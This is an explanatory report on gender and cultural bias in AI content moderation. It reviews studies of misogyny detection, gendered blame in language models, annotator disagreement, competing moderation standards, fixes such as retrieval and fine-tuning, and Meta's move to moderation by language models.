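The high scores may not reflect much knowledge of Hausa culture. Some of the sexist sentences came from English, so they express ideas that English speakers post online. Muhammad and colleagues took non-sexist training examples from a different collection, so a classifier could partly tell the two classes apart by style. The study's summary mentions many false positives on questions and idioms, but the study gives no count. About 87% of the people who defined sexism were men, so the dataset may also miss forms that women notice more often.

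### A cowshed in Polish

A classifier that is good at catching hate in general can also fail on abuse of women. For *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, Gajewska (2026) collected 867 Facebook comments about a media controversy involving Anna Lewandowska, a well-known Polish influencer. Of these, 377 were labelled as misogyny, 44 as gender stereotyping and 446 as neither.

She trained two classifiers on comments that moderators had removed from Wykop, a Polish social network, along with harmless ones. She tested the classifiers on both kinds of material, treating misogyny and stereotyping as one harmful class. The table gives their Macro-F1 scores.

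| Classifier | General hate | Misogyny | Misogyny, after training on similar comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish BERT | 0.875 | 0.568 | 0.753 |
| HerBERT | 0.830 | 0.507 | 0.760 |

Both classifiers did badly on misogyny, but in opposite ways. Based on error counts estimated from the published scores for 174 test comments, Polish BERT missed more than half of the harmful comments, while HerBERT caught most of them but also flagged about two-thirds of the neutral ones. Both were trained on the same examples of general hate, so the training data alone doesn't determine which way a classifier will err.

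Two Polish guard models, trained on broader safety data, scored 0.686 and 0.632 on misogyny without extra training. Their scores dropped less than the classifiers' did, but they still scored lower than classifiers trained on similar comments.

One comment in the collection reads *Wieśniara może wyjść z obory, ale obora z wieśniary nie wyjdzie!*, which roughly means that a peasant woman may leave the cowshed but the cowshed will never leave her. *Wieśniara* is a scornful word for a woman from a village, and the saying implies that a successful woman is still coarse underneath. Most of its words are about a farm building, so a classifier that had learned to detect swearing or threats might not flag it.

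The comment also shows how uncertain the labels are. It appears as an example of stereotyping, which Gajewska defines as lacking open hostility, yet it is plainly contemptuous. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 supplied the labels, and an expert decided where they disagreed. When an expert independently labelled 100 comments, GPT-5.5's labels matched the expert's on 79 and Grok 4.3's on 73. If both models misunderstood a Polish insult and agreed on the wrong label, that label would enter the dataset as correct.

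The drop in scores has more than one possible cause. The test comments came from a different website and concerned a single celebrity, so the classifiers faced a new topic and style as well as a new kind of abuse. Training on comments from the same controversy would help with all three. The study still gives platforms that want to protect women a practical reason not to rely on a good overall hate-speech score.

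### When the man and the woman change places

A model may also judge the same conduct differently depending on who did it. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (Prama, Fudolig and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 475 posts from a relationship-advice forum on Reddit, each describing a person and a partner who treated them badly. The researchers rewrote every post in four versions, one for each combination of male and female victim and perpetrator, and asked four models whether each version described partner violence.

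The table shows how often each model answered "yes". The study gives inconsistent names for the OpenAI model.

| Model | Man abuses woman | Woman abuses man | Woman abuses woman | Man abuses man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 19.7% | 16.4% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| OpenAI model | 16.2% | 12.2% | 14.8% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.3% | 31.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 4 | 31.1% | 30.6% | 40.1% | 36.3% |

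Prama and colleagues conclude that models overlook men abused by women. For Grok and the OpenAI model, the perpetrator's gender seems to matter more than the victim's, since both models detected less abuse whenever the perpetrator was a woman. Gemini and Llama hardly distinguished between men abusing women and women abusing men, and detected more abuse in same-sex couples. But when asked whether the perpetrator intended to control the victim, Llama's answer was yes in 31.9% of cases when a man abused a woman and in 21.7% when a woman abused a man.

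Nobody labelled the posts independently, so the study can show that the answers differ but not which ones are right. A threat from a much stronger partner may be more dangerous, so a model that took this into account wouldn't necessarily be biased. Gemini's results for two women and two men are also identical on all ten questions in the study, which looks more like a copying error than a finding.

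In *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency in a larger experiment on everyday quarrels. They took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, made four versions of each, and compared the verdicts of four models, including GPT-5 mini.

Changing one person's gender changed 5–19% of verdicts. Of those changes, 64–73% favoured women, and the rest went against them, as one would expect from random variation. The net shift in women's favour was 1.7–5.2% of all comparisons, and it came mostly from the gender of the person the writer was quarrelling with. Making that person a woman multiplied the odds that a model would blame the writer by 2.7 to 9.2, while making the writer a woman reduced those odds by 9–52%.

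In one post, the writer refuses to move near his partner's university because he doubts the degree is worth the rent and debt. When both partners were men, all four models judged the refusal reasonable. When the student was a woman instead, three judged the writer to be at fault, and one wrote that he had put his own finances above "his girlfriend's educational goals". Sharma and colleagues link this protectiveness to benevolent sexism, the attitude behind the comment that a woman is a jewel a man must guard.

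## Whose standard should decide when communities disagree?

A platform could retrain its model until it judged Egyptian comments as most Egyptians would. The model would probably stop flagging so much religious advice, but it might also learn to leave up any sexism that most Egyptians tolerate. Without retraining, the platform would hold Egyptians to norms from outside Egypt. Making the model more accurate can't solve this problem, because people disagree about which answers are correct.

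A platform could apply international human rights standards, follow the local community, follow the people a post targets, or keep the disagreement visible instead of settling it. Two invented comments show where these options differ. In one, a woman writes under a fashion video, "Sisters, cover your hair. It is our duty." In the other, a man writes, "Mona from the pharmacy goes around with her hair uncovered. Her family should be ashamed of her."

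### How two men can outvote one woman

Each group of annotators for MuDAS, the Arabic dataset, had two men and one woman. Suppose such a group labels the comment about Mona. The men see a fair criticism of one person and vote "not sexist", while the woman sees someone using public shame to control how women dress and votes "sexist". The dataset records "not sexist", and a classifier trained on it learns to leave such comments up.

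In a group like this, the woman's vote affects the label only when the men disagree with each other. If they agree on 85% of comments, she has no influence on those labels, however good her reasons are.

Keeping every vote in the training data doesn't fully solve this. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model that gives one answer per comment still makes the fewest errors by predicting the largest group's opinion. Replacing one of the men in the group with a second woman would help only if the women agreed. On most of the religious advice that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged in MuDAS, the woman had voted with the men.

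### How much do judgements of offensiveness vary?

For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), Davani, Díaz and colleagues recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. All participants reported reading and writing English well. Each rated 40 English social media comments, including five quality checks, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Of the 4,554 comments, half were likely to be ambiguous, and another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion.

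Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and in the region that included China, Singapore, South Korea and Vietnam (both 0.80). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed by more than chance would explain. Participants' age, gender and social status did not account for the differences. Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, which narrowed the regional differences but didn't remove them.

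These differences are much smaller than the disagreements within each region. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. Some of the individual variation may only reflect how people use a rating scale, but a person's country is still a poor guide to what they find offensive.

Participants also completed a questionnaire about six moral concerns. Two of them, Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation), helped explain the regional differences. People who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for Purity. A country's own average on either concern had no statistically reliable effect.

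Davani and colleagues suggest aligning models with people's moral concerns instead of focusing mainly on demographic groups. This would probably not settle the case of Mona, because the platform would still have to decide whose concerns should count. Someone who cares a great deal about Purity might be more offended by her bare hair than by the comment, while someone who cares more about harm might object to the comment.

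The study also found that scores from Perspective API, a commercial tool that rates how toxic a comment is, most closely matched the judgements of people in Latin America and the Arab countries, which complicates the idea that classifiers default to Western standards. Davani and colleagues suspect that this is because many of the workers who label training data live in the Global South. A company's location is therefore a poor guide to whose judgement its classifier reflects.

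### An older dispute about culture and women's equality

Political philosophers argued about a similar problem in the 1990s. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (Boston Review, 1997), Susan Moller Okin argued that special rights for minority cultures often conflict with equality between the sexes, and that we should resist such rights when they do. One of her examples was a French dispute over whether girls from North African families could wear headscarves at school.

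In *Varied Moral World*, a reply to Okin, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh agreed that respect for culture can't excuse forced marriage or the callous treatment of rape victims. But he thought outsiders were poor judges of other cultures' practices when there was no clear physical or psychological harm. Some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands, he wrote, chose the hijab partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. He thought French feminists who saw only subordination had misread them. Parekh wanted liberal societies to demand respect for basic rights "but go no further", because he expected a community under constant attack to close ranks and resist reform.

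Parekh called it patronising to treat women who reject feminism as indoctrinated, but conceded that they often are brainwashed. In *Susan Okin Responds*, Okin seized on this concession. She proposed consulting the women of a group separately from its spokesmen, especially young women, because they tend to have the most at stake. She expected older women to be less willing to change, partly because their status depends on having followed the rules and taught them to their children. She acknowledged that young women disagree about headscarves, which some see as a statement of identity and others as an imposition.

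Worry about imposing outside values can go too far. Anne Phillips writes in *Multiculturalism without Culture* that anxiety about cultural imperialism was making it difficult for feminists to call any practice oppressive.

Okin and Parekh were arguing about laws and group rights, so neither position can be applied directly as a moderation rule. Okin's objection to group rights gives a platform no reason to remove one believer's advice to others. Parekh's defence of the hijab depends on the girls having chosen it, so it doesn't justify a man trying to shame Mona out of making her own choice.

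### A single standard based on human rights

The Oversight Board judges Meta's decisions partly by international human rights standards, which Meta has voluntarily committed to respect. The main attraction of this approach is that a woman's protection doesn't depend on whether her neighbours approve of her. The Oversight Board applied a three-part test to the post mocking the beaten woman:

1. **Legality:** users and reviewers must be able to understand the rule. The Board found Meta's wording unclear, because users might not realise that a ban on mocking a "medical condition" covers serious injuries.
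2. **Legitimate aim:** the rule must serve a purpose such as protecting other people's rights. The Board accepted that Meta's bullying policy protects equality and the freedom of expression of the people whom bullies target.
3. **Necessity and proportionality:** the restriction must work, and no milder measure may be enough. The Board decided that only removal would stop the woman's image from spreading with the joke.

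Under this test, the advice to cover one's hair would probably stay up. Freedom of expression covers speech many people find offensive, and the comment threatens nobody. However, the Board also lets Meta ban some discriminatory posts because of the harm they do in large numbers, even if no single post causes violence. A critic could argue that thousands of comments telling women to cover up do similar harm. Accepting that argument would mean removing much ordinary religious speech.

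The case for removing the comment about Mona is stronger. The Board reasoned that online harassment drives women out of public life, so leaving such harassment up also restricts speech. But the Board was writing about a joke that justified a beating, and the comment about Mona mentions no violence.

Judges can disagree about how to apply even a single standard, which makes the outcome harder to predict. A later decision concerned posts about transgender people, one of which named a minor and called her a "boy who thinks he's a girl". A majority of the Board did not consider the posts bullying or harassment, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes company's 'hastily announced' hate speech policy changes*.

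Human rights law also does not fit companies neatly. It was originally meant to protect individuals from states, as San Martín (2023) notes in *Meta's Oversight Board*, and the Board accepts that a company may ban some speech that a government should not. In a 2001 talk, also called *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, Okin raised a related problem. She thought the Universal Declaration of Human Rights read like a document about men to which somebody had added women. She observed that it protects people from their governments, but the men who attack women are often their husbands, boyfriends or fathers.

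Governments also don't all accept the same rights. When Okin spoke, India, Iraq, Jordan and Morocco were among the countries that had reservations to the UN convention on discrimination against women, particularly its article on equality in marriage. The United States had not ratified the convention. Okin wanted human rights to cover women properly and didn't want culture to override them.

### The judgement of the local community

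Local people are the best judges of what a comment means. The Oversight Board relied on linguists to understand the Persian protest phrase, and a reviewer from Mona's town would know whether the man's words were mild gossip or an invitation to punish her. Local people also have a claim to a say in the rules because they have to live with them.

A platform can ask local reviewers what a post means and use a different standard to decide whether it stays, because understanding a comment doesn't give a majority the right to decide that a woman must put up with it.

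Under the local standard, the advice would probably stay up in Egypt, where annotators generally did not find such advice sexist. An Iranian woman who has faced punishment for going without a hijab might take the same words as a threat. The comment about Mona is a harder case, because it stays up if most people in her town think she deserves the criticism, and the people who decide may include those who are shaming her.

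Davani and colleagues themselves warn that defining harm by a culture's values can conflict with equality for marginalised groups within it. In their data, individuals differed much more than countries did, so it is doubtful that a country has one judgement to follow. Parekh's position is easier to defend because he combines respect for communities with a minimum of basic rights. A platform that adopted it would still have to decide whether freedom from public shaming over one's hair is one of those rights.

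### The judgement of the people targeted

People who live with abuse often recognise forms of it that others miss, and they are harmed when a moderator gets it wrong. The Indian project Uli chose its annotators on this premise. Gordon and colleagues argue similarly for giving LGBTQ+ annotators more weight when a comment concerns LGBTQ+ people.

This approach works well for Mona because the platform can ask her. She may know that the comment is a cousin's bad joke, or that it is the fiftieth such message that week.

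The advice is addressed to all Muslim women, and they disagree about it. A platform that recruits annotators through feminist organisations may get different answers from one that recruits through mosques. Both groups of annotators belong to the targeted population, so a platform can't use the principle to choose between them.

The target's judgement cannot always be decisive either. The Iranian caption was aimed at the man who confronted a woman about her hijab. If targets had the final say, he could have demanded the caption's removal. The platform first needs some other standard for deciding which targets need protection from abuse and which are facing deserved criticism.

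### Keeping the disagreement visible

Perspectivism is an approach to language technology that treats disagreement between annotators as information. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) describes it as a movement to publish individual labels and test models against them. According to *Perspectives in Play* (2025), the aim is to avoid suppressing minority views.

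Jury learning turns this idea into a moderation system. Gordon and colleagues trained a model on 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. The model learned to predict how each of the 17,280 annotators would rate a new comment, based on the text, the annotator's past ratings and the groups the annotator belonged to. An operator then chooses the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws many juries with that makeup, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

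The choice of seats can decide the outcome. Suppose the predicted rating of the comment about Mona is 0.8 for every man and 1.6 for every woman, and the system flags a comment if the jury's average is above 1:

average = (men × 0.8 + women × 1.6) / 12

With nine men and three women, the average is exactly 1, so the comment stays up. With eight men and four women, it is about 1.07, and the system flags the comment. Gordon and colleagues built a tool that searches for the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse a verdict, so an operator can see how much a decision depends on who is on the jury. Operators can also vary the jury by topic, for example by adding women when a post is about harassment.

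In a test, volunteer moderators from Discord and Reddit designed juries that had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool of annotators. These juries changed 14% of the verdicts. The model also predicted individuals' ratings better than a standard classifier, with an average error of 0.61 points instead of 0.90. The improvement was larger for Black annotators (from 1.12 to 0.65). The new verdicts reflected different people, but these results don't show that they were better. The moderators could choose jurors by race, gender and American political labels, which would be of limited use for moderating comments in Cairo.

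Jury learning makes the choice of standard explicit, but someone still has to make it. An operator who fills the seats in proportion to the local population follows the community. One who reserves most seats for women gives more weight to the people targeted, and a hostile government could fill them with men who agree with the comment about Mona. Even a jury of women could split on the advice. The platform could then send it to a human reviewer or add a warning, but if the only options are to keep or remove it, the platform has to choose one despite the disagreement.

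Perspectivist methods are also worse at predicting the judgments of the people they are meant to help. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and found that they did worse on annotators who often disagreed with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by about 2.5% of its maximum possible value. The number of comments an annotator had labelled made no reliable difference, so collecting more labels from the same dissenters may not help.

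Careless annotators also disagree with others and are hard to predict, which could explain part of this result. The study did not include jury learning or large language models. But if the pattern holds for them, a system that includes the outvoted woman on its jury will be more likely to mispredict her vote than the men's.

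## Which repairs have been shown to work?

A platform that has chosen a standard still has to get a model to apply it. The simplest repair is adding one sentence to the prompt, and the most demanding is having people review difficult posts for as long as the platform runs. The most promising results come from giving models facts about the post or the society. Telling a model to adopt an identity helps less, and training it on a society's survey answers has not reliably improved its judgement of offensive posts. Few of the tests measured gendered abuse separately.

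### Personas

A persona is an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a woman from Brazil. One example, cultural prompting, moved models' survey answers closer to those of most countries. The instruction contains no facts about the culture, so it can help only if the model has already learned them.

Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, examined what a cultural label draws out of Gemini 3 Flash. They asked it for metaphors about time, death, success, family and freedom, grounded in the culture of the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, or with no culture named. The prompt told it to avoid clichés. They ran each combination 20 times, converted every metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the metaphors in pairs:

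distance = 1 − cosine similarity

When a culture was named, the model's metaphors for death drew on something real in that culture but were more alike. The average distance between metaphors, where 0 means the same meaning, was 0.191 with no culture named, 0.076 for China and 0.066 for India. In 17 of the 20 Indian metaphors, a clay pot breaks and the air inside it rejoins the sky, an image from Hindu philosophy. Most of the Chinese ones described a fallen leaf returning to its roots.

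When no culture was named, the metaphors were somewhat more similar to the American ones than to those of other countries. They were reliably closer to the American metaphors in 6 of 20 comparisons and to the other country's in 2. The remaining 12 showed no reliable difference.

Chang and colleagues conclude that giving a model a cultural persona doesn't guarantee culturally grounded reasoning. They tested one model, in English, without human judges, and the task was writing metaphors, which is very different from moderation. Still, a moderator with a single stereotyped view of India would judge an argument between two Indians poorly.

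Tests on moderation itself give mixed results. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) tested three models and found that personas improved their hate speech labels but made their reasons match people's reasons less well. The personas also failed to reproduce the judgements of the groups they represented, and the models over-flagged with or without them. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found that political personas barely changed overall accuracy but consistently tilted verdicts along ideological lines, which a platform that checked only accuracy would not notice.

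### A note about the post

A moderation model often sees a comment without the video or article it responds to. Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (2025), in *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*, tested adding this context for 4,500 Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian comments from YouTube and TikTok. They wrote a short description of each of the 15 videos and the people in it, and added it to the prompt.

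| Model | Miss rate without note | Miss rate with note | False-positive rate without note | False-positive rate with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% | 20.9% | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.8% | 30.8% | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.7% | 21.5% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.3% | 37.4% | 3.8% | 7.5% |

With the notes, every model missed less abuse but wrongly flagged more harmless comments. Accuracy rose by 4 to 7 percentage points, so the notes did more than make the models quicker to flag. But about half of the comments in this test were toxic. If only 100 in 10,000 were, the notes would lead GPT-4.1 to catch 11 more toxic comments and wrongly flag about 85 more harmless ones. GPT-3.5 would catch 14 more and wrongly flag about 600 more.

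These models are old, and the two researchers wrote the notes and labelled the comments themselves, so they may have emphasised in the notes whatever had shaped their own labels. Some of the videos discussed sexism, but the main results don't separate the comments on those videos from the rest.

*RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026) gives more direct evidence about abuse of women. On a set of Italian comments containing implicit misogyny, adding the post's headline raised the detection score by 0.120 with English instructions and by 0.027 with Italian ones. The platform already has the headline, so supplying it takes almost no effort.

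### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) tried to do this cheaply for nine cultures, defined by language. It took 50 questions from the World Values Survey, used GPT-4 to reword them, and paired them with each society's typical answer. For the question of whether men make better political leaders than women, the training answer is "Disagree" for the English model and "Strongly agree" for the Arabic one, which represents Jordan and Iraq.

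Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on such answers cost about $6 per culture. Across 59 test sets, the resulting models beat ordinary GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average and roughly matched GPT-4, though Korean showed no clear gain. Scores improved with more rewordings up to about 500, but fell with 1,000.

The tests covered spam as well as hate speech and offensive language, and it is hard to see why opinions about political leaders would help a model recognise spam. Li and colleagues mention that GPT-3.5 often replied to test items with appeals for respect or said that it lacked context, while the fine-tuned models usually gave a clear verdict. That difference is a likelier cause of some of the improvement.

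*From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) retested the same method on newer small models, and the results support this explanation. In the version of Llama 3.1 8B already trained to follow instructions, the share of unusable answers fell from 21.2% to 10.8%, but the average F1 for detecting offensive posts also fell, from 30.0 to 28.0 out of 100. In the version without that training, the average F1 rose from 23.8 to 27.2.

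Adilazuarda and colleagues also checked whether each model had learned its own culture. If it had, the model trained on Korean answers should be the best of the ten at judging Korean posts. They divided its F1 on those posts by the highest F1 that any of the ten achieved, and averaged this ratio over all the cultures:

distinctiveness = average of (F1 of the culture's own model / highest F1 of any model)

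A distinctiveness score of 1 means that every culture's own model wins. Llama scored 0.76 after training on survey answers alone. Adding stories from NormAd, the etiquette test, raised its distinctiveness to 0.89 and its F1 for offensive posts to 40.9. The stories barely changed the F1 of a Gemma model (39.2 to 40.0) or a Qwen model (48.1 to 47.7). A model may therefore learn more from examples of behaviour than from opinions, but the evidence for better moderation comes from Llama alone.

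The method has a more basic problem with sexist content. A moderator of Arabic posts should know that many people in Jordan and Iraq prefer male leaders, but CultureLLM trains the model to give that preference as its own answer. Such a model might be less likely to flag a post saying women are unfit for office. Li and colleagues cite several misogyny datasets, but their main results don't show whether this happens because the tests are grouped into broader tasks such as hate speech and abuse.

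Researchers can also shift a model's values without retraining it, by adjusting its internal activity as it runs. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this along the two axes of the values map and found that the values were entangled, which limits how precisely researchers can shift one without affecting others.

### Training on local news and local examples

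Chan and colleagues, most of whom worked at the streaming company Spotify, used news instead of surveys. They trained a separate model for each of ten countries or regions in three steps:

1. A small language model, BERT, learned to summarise popular local news articles.
2. It then learned to write the reasons that moderators had given for their decisions on podcast excerpts.
3. A classifier on top of it learned to predict whether moderators would call an excerpt a violation.

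The American model was the best at ranking violations in American podcasts (AUC 0.948), and the British model was the best on British ones (0.880). But on Canadian podcasts the American model did better than the Canadian one (0.891 against 0.839), and on Australian ones the British and Australian models were about equal.

All ten models beat a version of BERT that had no news training. But that version had also skipped the second step, learning from moderators' reasons, which may account for some of the gain. Training on Indian news improved detection in British podcasts too, which suggests that recent English-language news helps wherever it comes from. The researchers had enough labelled violations to test only four markets, all Western and English-speaking, so the method has not been tested in markets where the cultural gap is widest.

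A more recent project trained guard models for eight Southeast Asian countries. Human-labelled examples are scarce there, so Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, had language models write prompts and responses about local food, festivals, politics and other subjects. Another model then judged each example ten times, on a five-step scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and the average became the harm score:

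harm score = sum of the ten ratings / 10

An example counts as harmful if its score is above 0.66, safe if it is below 0.33, and sensitive otherwise. If six of the ten judgements are "sensitive" (0.5) and four are "harmful" (1), they average 0.7, so the example counts as harmful even though most judgements were "sensitive". The method produced about 870,000 training examples per language. Thirty-two native speakers checked a sample and found about 92% of the labels correct.

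Tasawong and colleagues measured how well guard models ranked harmful prompts above safe ones, on a scale that runs to 100. On the harder of two sets of cultural prompts in Southeast Asian languages, their largest regionally trained model scored 61.7, compared with 47.6 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Google's ShieldGemma, which is more than twice the size of their model and has no special training on the region, scored 59.4. Regional training therefore seems to let a smaller model perform as well as a larger one, but its score is still far below 100.

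In early experiments, adding general safety data to SEA-Guard's training set made the model worse on cultural content. Like other guard models, SEA-Guard was trained to classify exchanges with a chatbot, so its scores may not carry over to social media posts.

### Looking up a community's explanations

For each post, retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, leaving the model unchanged. In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) built such a collection with Hindus, the largest religious minority in Bangladesh, and the Chakma, the country's largest Indigenous minority.

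For a month in late 2024, researchers ran a private online group where eleven Hindus and eleven Chakma shared posts that they found insensitive but the majority tended to see as harmless. Participants explained why, drawing on scripture, human rights documents and their own experience. This produced 132 examples with explanations, 53 about Hindus and 79 about the Chakma.

In one example, a Muslim user mocks people who are guarding temples and says to call him if the idols need breaking. A Hindu participant explained that even believers in a formless God often need an image or symbol to focus on. Several participants were from lower castes, which helped keep the collection from presenting only upper-caste views of Hinduism.

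A user of Mod-Guide enters a text and chooses a role for the moderator, such as teacher, judge or protector of minorities. The system finds the two passages in the collection closest to the text and passes them to GPT-4, which replies in Bengali. The reply usually explains the problem and suggests a gentler wording.

A Hindu expert and a Chakma expert compared GPT-4's replies to ten posts with and without retrieval. The Hindu expert found most of the replies without retrieval partly right but shallow. For a post saying that Hindus should not worship idols, the reply without retrieval only urged respect, while the reply with retrieval explained what idols mean to some worshippers. The Chakma expert pointed to a post telling people who want the army out of the hills that they don't know how little they know. Without retrieval, GPT-4 did not identify anything insensitive in the post. With retrieval,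 it described the remark as dismissive towards people in a region with a long history of military presence and displacement.

In a post aimed at Indigenous women, both versions flagged *upojati* ("sub-nation"), a term for ethnic minorities that many of them find offensive, but missed a vulgar sexual abbreviation directed at the women. The post was originally an image, and the system received only its text. Das and colleagues suggest that the missing image may have caused the error, or that the model may systematically overlook Indigenous women's concerns.

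Fifteen people from majority and minority groups then read feedback written in the five roles and picked the most useful. Their choices differed between Bengalis and Indigenous people, but not detectably between religions. A designer can use these choices to decide which role to offer, but they don't show that people preferred feedback with retrieval.

The larger weakness is that the test posts came from the same collection that Mod-Guide searches, so it could find an explanation of the very post it was judging. The test also included only posts that somebody had found insensitive, so it couldn't measure over-flagging. Mod-Guide might well flag a Muslim's sincere statement that his religion forbids idols, because it resembles some of the collected posts.

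Retrieval has had mixed results in detecting misogyny. In *RAGing Against Misogyny*, it improved detection on the Italian comments more than the headline did. Literature was the best source, with a score of 0.923, followed by slang at 0.916. On a second dataset, SBIC+, no source beat the score without retrieval, which was already 0.966 and left little room for improvement.

### Helping moderators from another culture

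Platforms lack native-speaking moderators for many languages. In *LLM-C3MOD*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) asked whether people from other countries could do the job with help. They first gave two students, one from Indonesia and one from Germany, 16 Korean comments translated into English. The students judged 56% of them correctly. The students marked a call to "root out pro-Japanese collaborators" as offensive because it sounded violent. Koreans use the phrase about people who served Japan's colonial government, and the Korean annotators had not considered it offensive.

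The researchers then built a system that works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o picks out expressions that may need explaining, searches the web and writes a factual note. The note must not say whether the comment is offensive.
2. Three copies of GPT-4o each read the comment and the note and give a verdict. If all three agree, that verdict is final.
3. If they disagree, three people from outside Korea read the same material and decide by majority vote.

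Park and colleagues tested the system on 171 Korean comments chosen because judging them takes cultural understanding. The models agreed on 143 (83.6%), so people had to review only the other 28. The system was right 78% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o on its own.

Most of that gain did not come from the people. The human moderators got 21 of the 28 disputed comments right. On those comments, the three copies of GPT-4o gave 45 correct verdicts in total, which means that two of the three were right on 17 of them. A majority vote of the models would therefore have got 17 right without any human help, so the people added four correct decisions, or about two percentage points. The notes and the voting seem to have supplied the rest. (The study's text says that GPT-4o alone got only 43% of the disputed comments right, but its results table gives 67%, which is the figure that fits the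 overall 71%.)

The system also has no way to catch errors that the models share. In 31 of its 38 mistakes, all three models agreed on the wrong answer. The original Korean annotators had disagreed on 17 of those 31 comments, so some of these "mistakes" are really disputes. On the other 14, the annotators had all agreed on the correct answer.

Accuracy rose from 60% to 80% on comments that depend on internet culture, such as memes, and from 69% to 78% on those that depend on Korean sentiment. It fell from 78% to 75% on those that depend on factual knowledge, a difference of about two comments. In a separate trial with 12 comments, the notes raised three outsiders' accuracy from 22% to 61%, but they judged the same comments twice, so seeing them again may also have helped.

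### How the repairs compare

The table separates repairs that mainly supply missing knowledge from those that mainly change how a model judges.

| Repair | Mainly changes | Tested on | Effect on the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Judgement | Hate speech | Over-flagging persists |
| Note about the post | Knowledge | Toxic Balkan comments, Italian misogyny | Balkan test: miss rate down 11–18 points, false-positive rate up 1–6 |
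| Training on survey answers | Judgement | Offensive posts in about ten languages | Not separated in the main results |
| Training on local news and moderators' decisions | Both | Podcasts in four English-speaking countries | Not separated in the main results |
| Training on synthetic local examples | Both | Prompts and replies in Southeast Asian languages | Not separated in the main results |
| Retrieval | Knowledge | Posts about Bangladeshi minorities, misogyny | Mod-Guide: over-flagging not measured |
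| Notes, model votes and human review | Both | Korean offensive comments | Not separated in the main results |

The Iranian protest phrase is a good candidate for the knowledge repairs. A note explaining that Persian speakers use it as a figure of speech would remove the main reason for taking the post down, if the platform's rules let the moderator consider the note.

The Egyptian comment telling women that the hijab is a duty is a harder case. GPT-5.6 Terra probably already had the information that many Muslims believe this, so another explanation of the belief might change nothing. Its prompt left out the boundary cases in the annotators' guidelines, and adding them might help more.

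Retrieval can also bring in a standard of judgment along with the facts, because verdicts depend on whose explanations are in the collection. Das and colleagues deliberately collected the views of minorities, and their system reflects that choice. Unlike fine-tuning, retrieval lets anyone with access to the collection see which explanation influenced a verdict and correct it. Training on annotators' split votes, which barely changed accuracy on Arabic comments, provides no record of what influenced a verdict.

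Of the repairs tested here, only the headline and retrieval have results specifically for misogyny. The 7-point gain on Korean comments might not carry over to abuse of women. Gajewska found this problem with Polish classifiers of general hate.

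## What changes when platforms let language models do the reviewing?

By June 2026, language models handled about half of the review requests that Meta once sent to people. The change could bring moderation to languages in which almost nobody reviewed posts before. But Meta's headline results are averages, which can improve even if moderation in one language gets worse. European law requires large platforms to report accuracy for 24 languages, which don't include Arabic, Hindi or Burmese.

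### Meta's change, from March to November 2026

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would move content enforcement to "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors (*Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*). These systems use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

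Meta said the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, "far beyond" its previous coverage of about 80 languages. Comparing a share of people with a number of languages doesn't show how much coverage grew. Most people online speak one of a few dozen languages, and the old 80 probably already covered a large majority of people online. *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by four co-chairs of the Oversight Board (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), repeated the claim as 98% of the languages people speak online, which would be a much larger expansion. Meta also didn't say how accurate a system has to be in a language to count as covering it.

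Meta said the systems can adapt to cultural nuance, regional code words and slang. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives the example of a website posing as a sporting goods shop, where the system detected a real logo next to unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. In Meta's other early results, the systems stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, cut user reports of celebrity impersonation by 80%, and caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with 60% fewer mistakes. These gains are useful, but none shows whether a system can tell a threat from a figure of speech.

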